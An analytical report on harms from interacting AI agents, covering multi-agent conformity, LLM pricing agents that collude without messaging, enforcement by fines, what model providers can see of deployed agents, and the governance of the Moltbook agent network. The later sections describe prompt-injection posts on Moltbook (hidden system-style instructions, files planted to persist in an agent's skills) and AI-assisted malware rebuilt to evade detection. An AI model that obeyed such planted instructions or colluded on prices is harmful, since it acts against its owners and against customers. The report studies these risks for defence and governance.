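Agents that exchange arguments can do worse than agents that only see each other's answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes debates that made groups less accurate, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. The models often gave up a correct answer to agree with their peers. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), one hostile agent that argued for wrong answers cut a group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%, and adding agents or rounds of debate helped little. Some of that damage can be traced to the hostile agent, but the amount depends on how readily the others agree.

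The people who assemble the group have some control over this. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* tested a lead agent that solved problems with a misleading adviser. The lead agent's instructions, the task, the number and order of agents, and the agents' names strongly influenced whether it accepted the adviser's wrong answers. The agent builder or deployer decides most of these, and the model provider may never learn what they chose.

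### Coordination without messages

Unlike in the opinion experiments, agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) could not see what the others chose. Each of ten GPT-4.1 agents proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know how many others were playing, and they were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too high and all ten agents lower their numbers by 20, the total drops by 200 and ends up 180 too low. The group does better if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

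Riedl tested three sets of instructions, each on 200 groups of agents. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent an invented personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. With the third set, agents developed the most distinct roles and worked most clearly towards the shared target, although nobody had assigned roles.

The practical benefit is less clear, because the three sets did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. The evidence for coordination also depends on pooling many groups. In one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which is no more than chance would produce.

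The ability to coordinate helps players in a guessing game, but two competing sellers could use it at their customers' expense. The sellers also have better information than the players, since each can usually see the other's exact price.

### Pricing agents that avoid a price war

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents competing products and let them set prices for 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate or avoid a price war.

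In this market, a product that costs 1 to make would sell for about 1.47 if the firms competed and about 1.92 if one owner set both prices. The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the version that repeated the importance of profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a single owner would have.

The agents' written plans help explain this, since some included warnings against starting a price war. To check whether such warnings affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had originally, whereas it set lower prices when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor.

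When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not. Two honest sellers could each get this answer, use the model to set prices and still overcharge their customers.

Fish and colleagues also found high prices when demand was noisy, when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent, and with the newer model GPT-5.2. They point out that real agents might have more ways to collude than theirs did. In a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, agents that had other means of communication used them to collude.

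### Changing the instructions or the marketplace

The easiest remedy is to reword the instructions. Fish and colleagues' second version of the instructions encouraged agents to explore aggressive options and reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were substantially lower with this version, but still above the competitive level. Agents without the reminder answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more, so the reminder added no new information.

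A deployer can change the model's instructions without access to its inner workings, but has little reason to, because the wording that lowered prices also lowered profits. A regulator would struggle to write a rule about wording, because neither version mentions collusion and both look innocent.

A marketplace can instead change what a seller gains by cutting its price. In the market above, if both sellers charge 1.92, each earns about 34 per period. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.66 earns about 41 until its competitor reacts, a gain of 22%. If the marketplace showed buyers only the cheaper product, a seller could earn about 55 by cutting its price to 1.80, a gain of 64%. The marketplace would need only the posted prices to apply this rule.

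The rule gives a seller more reason to cut its price, but it also makes retaliation more damaging, because the competitor can take every customer back with a slightly lower price. A seller that expects this may decide not to cut. The calculation therefore doesn't establish that prices would fall, and buyers also lose the choice between two products. The effect on prices may depend on how the agents learn. Fish and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest on how platforms can be designed to protect consumers from pricing algorithms. Those algorithms used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that needs long training, so language models may respond differently to the same design.

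### A written ban compared with fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with outside enforcement. It used a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms sell the same two products and each firm makes one of them more cheaply than its competitor. In every round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, and the more they make in total of a product, the lower its price. In the original experiment, language-model agents divided this market without exchanging messages, so that each firm dominated one product.

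Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, an outside enforcer monitored the market and punished violations. The researchers sorted the results into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product.

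| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Outside enforcer | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

With the ban, the number of severe cases fell from 45 to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ban's effect varied between models. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. With the enforcer, only 5 of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion.

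The enforcer was an ordinary program, not a language model. It compared the firms' quantities and market shares with fixed thresholds. A firm that crossed them received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. A firm could recover its good standing by competing again. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

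The design follows a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, *p* is the probability that the enforcer detects it and acts, and *S* is the agent's expected loss when that happens. If collusion brings an extra $300 and the enforcer catches it half the time, the loss must be at least $600. An agent that only maximizes profit then has a reason to stop, even if it ignores every written rule.

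This enforcer needed accurate records of what each firm produced and the power to take money from the firms or exclude them. The operator of a shared venue could have both. The enforcer did not need access to the model's parameters or to the agents' private plans. A model provider would usually lack the market records. It might also supply only one of the two firms, which matters because pairs of firms with different models colluded about as much as pairs with the same model. The enforcer reduced collusion in all six combinations that the researchers tried.

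The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the enforcer also sent every agent a notice each round that listed what it was monitoring and explained how to recover from a penalty. The three conditions do not separate the effect of the fines from the effect of these notices. Second, the program punished firms partly for specialisation and dominance, which the researchers also used to measure success. A firm could therefore learn to stay below the thresholds while keeping prices high in some other way.

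Most importantly, the tiers measure how the firms divided the market, not what customers paid. Given the costs and demand in the original experiment, ordinary competition would lead each firm to make about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, and both products would sell for about 63. Firms in that experiment often ended up near 80 and 5 units. The tiers would count this as severe collusion, even though the higher total output would lower the price to about 57.5. A firm with almost no competition for a product could raise the price later, but the tiers don't record whether it did.

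Total profit was 16% lower with the enforcer than without rules. Since this figure includes the fines, it doesn't measure how much customers gained. The experiment is good evidence that enforceable penalties change how agents behave when a written ban does not, but weaker evidence that those penalties make customers better off.

### Small markets and older models

Both market experiments had only two firms. With more sellers, each has more to gain by undercutting the rest, so high prices may be harder to sustain. But an enforcer would have more firms to watch and more patterns to recognise. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave markets with three or more firms, and firms that can message each other, to future work.

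Enforcement is also unusually easy in the laboratory. The enforcer knows who the two firms are, and neither can leave and return under a new name. No new competitor can enter, and the profits and fines are only numbers in a prompt. A real company could respond to a fine by moving its sales to another marketplace or replacing its agent with one better at avoiding detection. These experiments also don't reproduce the storm example, in which agents hoard a limited stock, so we can't tell from them whether fines or a cap on holds would work better there.

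Most of the opinion and naming experiments used copies of one model, whereas an open environment would mix agents from many providers. The experiments also did not include people who combine agents for a harmful purpose. Such people can do this with models that each pass a safety check, and without breaking any marketplace rule.

The models in these experiments are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and newer models may be better in some respects and worse in others. The high prices persisted with GPT-5.2, and De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely. However, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models which reason before they answer are harder to persuade. De Marzo and colleagues had switched reasoning off or set it to a minimum in several of their models, so their groups might have conformed less with it on. But in Riedl's guessing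 game, agents using the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless loops while trying to interpret the group's feedback.

When one company controls all the agents, Reid and colleagues recommend that it check simulations against records of real use and increase the agents' exposure in stages. This is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, because one company's staged test cannot include everything its agents will later interact with.

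## What model providers can see of the agents built on their models

The enforcer in the laboratory market had complete records of what both firms produced. Model providers know much less about the agents built on their models. How much a provider knows depends mainly on whether it built the agent or only sells access to the model.

### Thirty agents, three families of models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, selected from 95 candidates found through AI-assisted searches. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, plan how to reach a complex goal, take actions that change its environment and handle varied tasks. It also had to be open to the public, suitable for general use and ready to run without programming skills, and it needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online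 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 are chat products, 5 are browser agents and 13 are platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own workflows.

Almost all leading agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions are Chinese products, whose developers use their own models. A rule for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore affect most of the leading agents outside China.

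This count treats a product with a million users the same as one with a thousand. It also doesn't measure the share of agents in each market that a provider serves, which decided how many travellers got a seat in the storm example. The selection rules favoured large companies and left out specialised agents and agents that companies use only internally. Staufer and colleagues accept that smaller agents may follow other patterns. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among several providers' models, so a deployer that dislikes one provider's rules can switch.

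OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of the 30 products. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such firms to build most of the widely used systems. They don't yet build most of the products counted here, although counting users instead might give a different result.

A provider that builds the agent itself sees far more than one that only supplies the model. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and it can see the context in which the agent works. For Breeze, a product of the business-software company HubSpot, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies templates, and the customer fills them in and decides what triggers the agent. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and that the customer cannot inspect the model. They conclude that across such chains "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

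But Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, so a change in how OpenAI trains them would affect every Breeze agent, even if OpenAI had never seen a customer's template.

The public can check little of this. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, and all four are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers used only public information and received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents, so the other companies may have run tests they did not publish.

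### Secrecy and ignorance about use

A provider that publishes nothing about how people use its model may be withholding the information or may not have it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of both. The researchers scored 13 model developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses how many people use its products. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because 55 indicators were new and several others were stricter than before.

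Developers scored especially low on what happens after release. They met 25% of the indicators on usage data, 29% of those on impact and 43% of those on monitoring. No developer published detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lacked information from deployers about how much customers used their models and for what purposes. Yet they had the highest scores on usage data, at 80% and 100%, partly because a developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it. A company can therefore score high by being open about what it doesn't know, even if it sees little of how its models are used.

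A duty to publish would make public any records providers are withholding about the agents built on their models. Where providers lack this information, the duty would achieve little unless deployers also had to give it to them.

### What passes through a provider's service

Suppose a shop runs a pricing agent on a hosted model, which stays on the provider's computers. The exchange between the shop and the provider goes roughly as follows.

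1. The shop's software sends the provider a request. It contains the agent's instructions, a list of available tools and as much history as the shop chooses to include, such as a competitor's recent prices.
2. The model returns either text or a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as "set the price to 1.80".
3. The shop's software carries out the tool call, changes it, ignores it or shows it to an employee for approval.
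4. If the agent needs the result, the shop's software includes it in a later request. Otherwise the provider never receives it.

The provider also knows which account sent each request and when. It can see what the agent was told and what the agent proposed to do, but often not what the agent then did.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes limits on what a provider can see of its customers' agents. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who use its models through an API, which lets outside software send requests. It had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it analysed each call in isolation. It could not tell whether the financial trades its models ordered were carried out, and it believed that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were safety tests. An agent that seemed to act alone might have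 had a human reviewing its actions at a later step that Anthropic could not see.

The sample still supports some useful estimates. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. These figures depend on Claude's classifications of the calls, which Anthropic's staff could not check against the underlying data because of privacy constraints.

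Anthropic sees much more of Claude Code, its own programming agent. It can follow a session from start to finish, including when the agent stops to ask a question and when the user interrupts. For example, it found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

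A provider can thus answer questions about its own agent that it cannot answer about its customers' agents. But Claude Code users mostly write software, so even detailed records of their sessions would reveal little about travel bookings or retail prices.

### What the provider does not see

Some of the information that model providers lack is in the deployer's other software. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service then classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. The employee's passing stress ends up in a formal report. If the provider hosted the language model, it would see a request to respond to a crisis and have no reason to suspect that an earlier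 step had mistaken passing stress for one.

Other gaps come from how providers sell their models. Some sell through other companies' services and may receive no usage data from them. Wan and colleagues therefore ask about usage only in channels where the developer has such data. Contracts can also limit what a provider may keep or examine. A provider receives no data from sessions on a rival's model, or from copies of an open-weight model that run outside any provider's service.

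Providers also have difficulty telling who is on the other side of a conversation. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that participants in AI supply chains are often anonymous to one another, and that different sources can produce the same output, so one can't reliably tell from a message which model wrote it. For example, when a company's purchasing agent receives an offer, the agent's provider can read it but may not know whether it came from a person, a simple program or a rival's model.

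Suppose that each agent's owner chooses a provider independently and that one provider serves a share *s* of all agents. In an interaction among *n* agents, the chance that all of them use that provider, which would let it see the whole interaction, is *s*ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Share of agents served | Both of 2 agents | All of 5 agents | At least one of 5 agents |
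|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 1% | 92% |
| 75% | 56% | 24% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | almost 100% |

A provider whose models run 40% of the agents will nearly always have some record of a five-agent interaction but almost never a complete one. In practice, owners do not choose models independently. A company that connects five of its own agents may run them all on one model, and the provider then sees every agent. The table applies better to agents that meet by chance.

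Whether a partial record is enough depends on the harm. After the storm, the provider with 40% of the agents served 4,000 of the 10,000 travellers. About half of its agents would have held three seats each, and the other half would have found none. If later requests included the booking results, the provider could have noticed this pattern without its rivals' records, because its customers were a fair sample of all the travellers. It would still not have known how many seats existed or how many people spent the night in a station.

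A provider that serves only one of two competing pricing agents can also see evidence of price-matching. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each agent saw its competitor's past prices as well as its own, so either agent's provider would have received both sets. To judge whether the prices were too high, the provider would also have needed to know the sellers' costs and how strongly customers react to prices.

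A false belief that spreads from agent to agent is harder to trace with partial records. Suppose the contact list that an agent invented passes through five agents, each built on a different provider's model. Only the first provider has records showing that the list was invented, and the damage may appear only in the last provider's records. The providers in between just see an agent receive a plausible claim and repeat it.

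So the objection that central actors cannot see interaction harms is too general. A provider can use a sample to detect a harm that repeats across many similar agents, if it knows what to count. It is much less likely to detect a harm that depends on a particular chain of events across several providers.

### Campaigns that providers have stopped

The strongest evidence that central monitoring works comes from cases of deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to Russia. The operator used AI to choose targets, write phishing emails, break into accounts and sort the stolen data. When security software detected the operator's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

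Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the operator had targeted, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Each organisation could at best have discovered the attack on itself, but Anthropic could connect the attacks because the operator had planned and run them with its models.

However, the company stopped the campaign only after the operator had taken emails from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer.

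Anthropic also could not confirm everything it read. Criminals who broke into an energy company said they could control the charging current of electric cars in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim, because it could see the messages and tool calls they sent through its service but not the chargers themselves.

The provider may also know that an account is malicious without knowing much about what its owner did. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned other accounts in that period too, but chose these because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' methods thoroughly.

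It is difficult to calculate a success rate from such cases because nobody knows how much misuse Anthropic missed. The September cases are also not typical, since the company selected them for being notable and new. Some of the leads may not have come from its own monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools and enforcement team.

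These cases also differ from interaction harms because each had a culprit whose account the provider could ban. Investigators looking for malicious intent after the storm would have overlooked 4,000 ordinary travel agents, and banning any of them would have punished a customer for a sensible precaution. A provider would instead need monitoring that counts outcomes across many individually harmless sessions. Anthropic's study of tool calls comes closer because it grouped similar actions from different customers, but it measured risk and autonomy rather than shortages or prices.

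A provider may have the records and still not recognise a problem in them. A monitor built to catch malicious requests could miss an agent that quietly does its work badly, even when the provider's own staff use that agent.

### Could providers pool what they see?

Providers that each see part of an interaction could combine their records. The table above suggests that if several providers that together serve 75% of agents pooled everything, their chance of having both sides of a two-agent exchange would be 56%, up from 16% for a single provider with 40% of agents. The chance of having records from all five agents in a chain would rise from 1% to 24%. Pooling would help most with pairs, and most longer chains would still have a gap.

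Providers already share some information about attackers. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and it publishes case studies partly so that other developers can recognise similar patterns on their services. Other companies sometimes see different evidence of the same operation. In July 2026 Microsoft described how attackers were stealing data from hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi systems, a method that the espionage group in Anthropic's report also used. Anthropic could add how the group used AI to build and run its operation.

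This kind of sharing works because the companies know what to look for. A malicious web address or piece of malware is harmful wherever it turns up, so one company can list it and another can search for it. A request to hold three seats is not suspicious in itself. To find an interaction harm, providers would have to share data about ordinary customers, perhaps continuously, before anyone knew that something was wrong.

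Providers would also have to match their records. If an agent on one model sends a message to an agent on another, the same text should appear as an output in one provider's records and as an input in the other's. The providers could compare short digital fingerprints of messages instead of the messages themselves. But the records would no longer match if a deployer's software translated, shortened or reformatted the text. Matching would also miss agents like the travellers', which affect one another without exchanging any text.

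Privacy law would permit some kinds of information sharing more easily than others. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to process personal data for a legitimate interest, unless the affected person's interests outweigh it. Recital 49 recognises network and information security as such an interest, which gives a fairly clear basis for sharing the details of a hacking campaign. It would be harder to justify sharing the travel plans of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, especially if totals would serve the same purpose.

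Exchanging commercially sensitive information can also fall under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Rivals would learn little about one another's business from a list of stolen access keys, but records detailed enough to detect collusion between pricing agents would contain current prices, costs and sales plans. Sharing those records among companies that also sell to the same customers could make collusion easier.

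A central body like the one Gardhouse and colleagues propose could reduce both risks if it received the data and returned only totals or warnings. It could count failed bookings across all providers without telling any of them who the travellers were. But it could not supply facts that no provider had recorded, such as whether a customer's software carried out a trade.

Agents could also identify themselves to the websites they use, which requires no pooled records. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each web request, and the receiving site checks it against a key that OpenAI publishes, so the site can be confident that the request came from that agent. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that did this. Seven published stable names and network addresses that sites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as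 ordinary Chrome browsers.

If providers had to sign their own agents' requests, websites could tell which product sent a request, which they mostly cannot do today. This duty would be harder to apply to agents that other companies build on a provider's model, because those agents' requests to websites may never pass through the provider's systems. A signature also would not identify the person using the agent, so it would not be enough to enforce a limit of one hold per traveller.

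## Moltbook: what the operator of a shared platform could change

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment, vote and collect a reputation score called karma, much as people do on Reddit. Thousands of people sent agents there, so it gives a rare record of how a platform operator's rules affect agents with many different owners.

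### One file for thousands of agents

Agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that runs continuously on the owner's computer. The owner chooses which company's model the agent uses and writes a file describing the agent's personality. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw starts the agent on a checklist of recurring tasks, known as its heartbeat.

According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), when an owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent adds an item to its checklist telling it to fetch the latest version of a file from Moltbook's server and follow it. The agent then reads the feed and may comment or post. By editing that file, the operator could change the routine of thousands of agents without access to their models or their owners' computers.

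No model provider had this kind of control over agents that ran on its rivals' models. About 1.5% of agents named their model in their profile, and 89% of that group listed Anthropic's Claude, but this sample is too small and self-selected to show how many agents Anthropic could have reached.

Anthropic intervened once. *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that as insecure early versions of OpenClaw spread, Anthropic sent Steinberger a legal letter demanding that he change the project's name to one with no association with Claude. He did, and the software kept spreading. De Mooy takes this as a sign that rules for individual models cannot deal with problems between systems. This is weak evidence, because the letter didn't demand that Steinberger make the software safer.

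### Six changes in forty days

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had saved 41 copies of the platform's instruction files over roughly the same period. The researchers compared successive copies, found six changes, and measured activity before and after each one.

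| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
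| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following other agents | All posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | A redesigned checklist, with an instruction not to post just because time has passed | All posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

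Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts and welcome newcomers, but this advice was not in the checklist that agents carried out, and they largely ignored it. About 97% of comments received no upvotes, and 91% of authors never commented under their own posts.

The results are less clear than that conclusion suggests. After new agents were limited, their first-day posts barely changed. Almost the whole drop in their activity was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, far below the limit of 20. The limit could have this effect if a few very active newcomers had written nearly all the comments. But comments across the platform also fell at about that time, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day to under 10,000, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

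The cryptocurrency rule also looks less effective on closer inspection. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83%, but the published shares imply that all other posts there fell by about 79%, so cryptocurrency's share of the community dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7% in the first week. It had fallen to 15.1% by the week before 25 February, but then rose to 53.1%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues count the puzzle as a failure because that rebound followed it and the share of posts flagged as spam nearly doubled. But two-thirds of posts were then waiting for verification, and the number of verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, so the puzzle may have kept most of the additional posts out of public view. The researchers could still collect the waiting posts through Moltbook's public data interface, and other agents may have been able to read them there too. The operator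 also loosened the rules on following other agents at the same time, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated using these data.

The March redesign is the best evidence that the operator's words could change behaviour, because posts fell by 48% after it. But only four days of data follow the redesign, and posting was still above its level before the late-February surge. The redesign also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%.

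The 5 February change shows that an operator can also cause an interaction problem. Checking in more often is harmless for any single agent, but when all of them did it, they wrote posts much faster than they commented on them, and most posts got no response.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Some of the operator's rules, including the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, existed only as text in a file. Such a rule affects agents that fetch the file and follow it, but not a person who posts through a script, while a limit enforced by the server affects both.

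Moltbook did not always enforce its limits. One of the busiest agents recorded 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. If many of these were comments, Moltbook cannot have been enforcing the 20-second pause between comments.

In the laboratory market, a written ban on collusion barely reduced it. Written instructions probably worked better on Moltbook because an agent gives up nothing by posting less often, whereas a seller that stops colluding gives up profit. The owners who promoted cryptocurrency did have money at stake, and the posts that came back were theirs.

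Moltbook was also easy to leave because the stakes were low. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 93% had stopped doing so before the last two days of the study. An owner who disliked a rule could delete Moltbook from the agent's checklist and lose little. After the storm, by contrast, a traveller who rejected the booking system's cap would have had no other way to get a seat. A venue that controls something people need can therefore impose stricter rules than Moltbook could, although it may lose customers if it has close competitors.

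### Harmful posts that stayed up

In *When Agents Talk*, the research firm 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days and labelled 18.3% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labelled manipulative, a category the researchers warn may include harmless rhetoric. The 3,378 malicious posts, 1.5% of the total, are firmer evidence because a security expert reviewed them by hand.

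One of these posts offered agents free access to a Claude model through an unknown server, whose owner could have read everything the agents sent. Another asked agents to download a file into the folder that stores their skills, so that the file's instructions would remain after the agents left Moltbook.

On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one person published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. Some contained hidden text that imitated system instructions and told any agent reading it to upvote posts and follow accounts. The operator could have cut the 4,999 posts to ten by enforcing a limit of ten posts a minute per account, which would not have required understanding what the posts said. Moltbook added a test for new posts in early February, but 10a Labs notes that a person or a language model can solve it.

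Harmful activity was also concentrated in a few accounts, which would have made a moderator's job easier. In a larger sample of 2.5 million posts and comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 27.6% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten of the 30,528 accounts wrote a fifth of that material. Their posts and comments received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, so voting did not restrain them. An automated classifier assigned the labels, and some are surely wrong, but a person could review ten accounts.

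Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that posts containing attacks scored on average six times as high as other posts. They conclude that a platform's design shapes its threats as much as the models do. But the average is a poor guide to what agents liked. Four posts received about 2.8 million points, more than half of the total for attack posts, and another post from the same period included working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system.

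The analysis of responses to attacks is more useful. About 5% of responses complied, 7.5% were defensive, and 17% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. Model providers could therefore train agents to be much more suspicious.

None of these studies measured how many agents ran a malicious command. The operator could not have measured it either, because the command would run on the owner's computer. The provider of a hosted model would at least see the post and the command its model proposed, so it is better placed than the operator to notice that agents are acting on the post. The operator is better placed to remove the post for everyone.

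Most of this harm had a culprit, such as a spammer or a thief. It would become an interaction harm if deceived agents passed the instructions on to other agents, but the studies did not track whether this happened.

### Who was behind the agents

The security company Wiz found a flaw that let anyone read Moltbook's database and edit its posts. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. The operator did not limit how fast someone could register agents and could not check that an account belonged to an AI. The founder, Matt Schlicht, had said that AI wrote all of the platform's code. Moltbook fixed the security holes within about three hours of Wiz's first message, so the operator could act quickly once told of a problem.

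Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allowed each account on the social network X to claim only one agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents, almost all of them to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion seems to contradict the count of owners, but they would have found the same pattern if one person had used fifty X accounts, and 71% of the accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description.

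Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, among 13.7% of agents. In the largest operation, 136 agents with different names posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times. Limits on each agent do little to stop an owner who can register another hundred agents.

The number of registered agents is also much higher than the number that took part. De Marzo and colleagues counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by October 2026, 12% of the registered total.

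People also influenced what the active agents did. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can run at any hour. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people staged some of the most viral posts, including one in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, as summarised in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), found that an agent's behaviour depended mainly on its owner's personality file and little on how other agents responded.

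That makes Moltbook a limited test of interaction harms. Agents in the laboratory opinion groups changed their positions to follow the majority. But if agents on Moltbook mostly ignored one another, the operator had less interaction to govern than you would expect from the number of comments.

### Where a false belief would spread

De Marzo and colleagues have since extended their study to eight months, covering 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. They write that Moltbook's network has no epidemic threshold, the spreading rate below which an infection dies out, so misinformation could persist indefinitely and reach every agent through the hubs.

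Their own data no longer support this well. During the launch phase, the number of comments per post followed a power law. If a network's degrees follow such a distribution, the threshold can vanish as the network grows. Over the full eight months, a lognormal distribution fits the most-discussed posts better. This distribution is still very uneven, but its mean square is finite, so a network whose degrees followed it would keep a positive threshold.

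Comment counts are also only a rough guide to which agents influence one another, because an agent may act on a post without commenting, or comment without taking in its content. The researchers excluded posts flooded by spam bots. This makes sense for studying ordinary discussion, but it leaves out some of the content most likely to cause harm.

Every post and comment on Moltbook passes through the operator's server. If the operator blocks a malicious instruction there, the instruction cannot spread on Moltbook, however the agents are connected. About 62% of all comments are on the 0.5% of posts that have at least 100 comments, so a moderator could cover much of the discussion by checking only those threads.

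The operator also caused some of the concentration of posts in one community. Every example post in Moltbook's instruction files used the "general" community, which received 63% of all posts in the Passau data. Varying the examples might have spread posts across more communities.

### Meta takes over

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was also hiring the co-founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr. OpenAI had hired Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, the month before, so the people behind both Moltbook and OpenClaw now work for large AI developers. But OpenClaw's code is still open, and hiring Steinberger gives OpenAI no control over the copies on other people's computers.

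The terms of service changed within days. The January version made agents responsible for what they posted and owners responsible for monitoring them. Under the new terms, Digital Today reported, users are fully responsible for what their agents do and must be at least 13.

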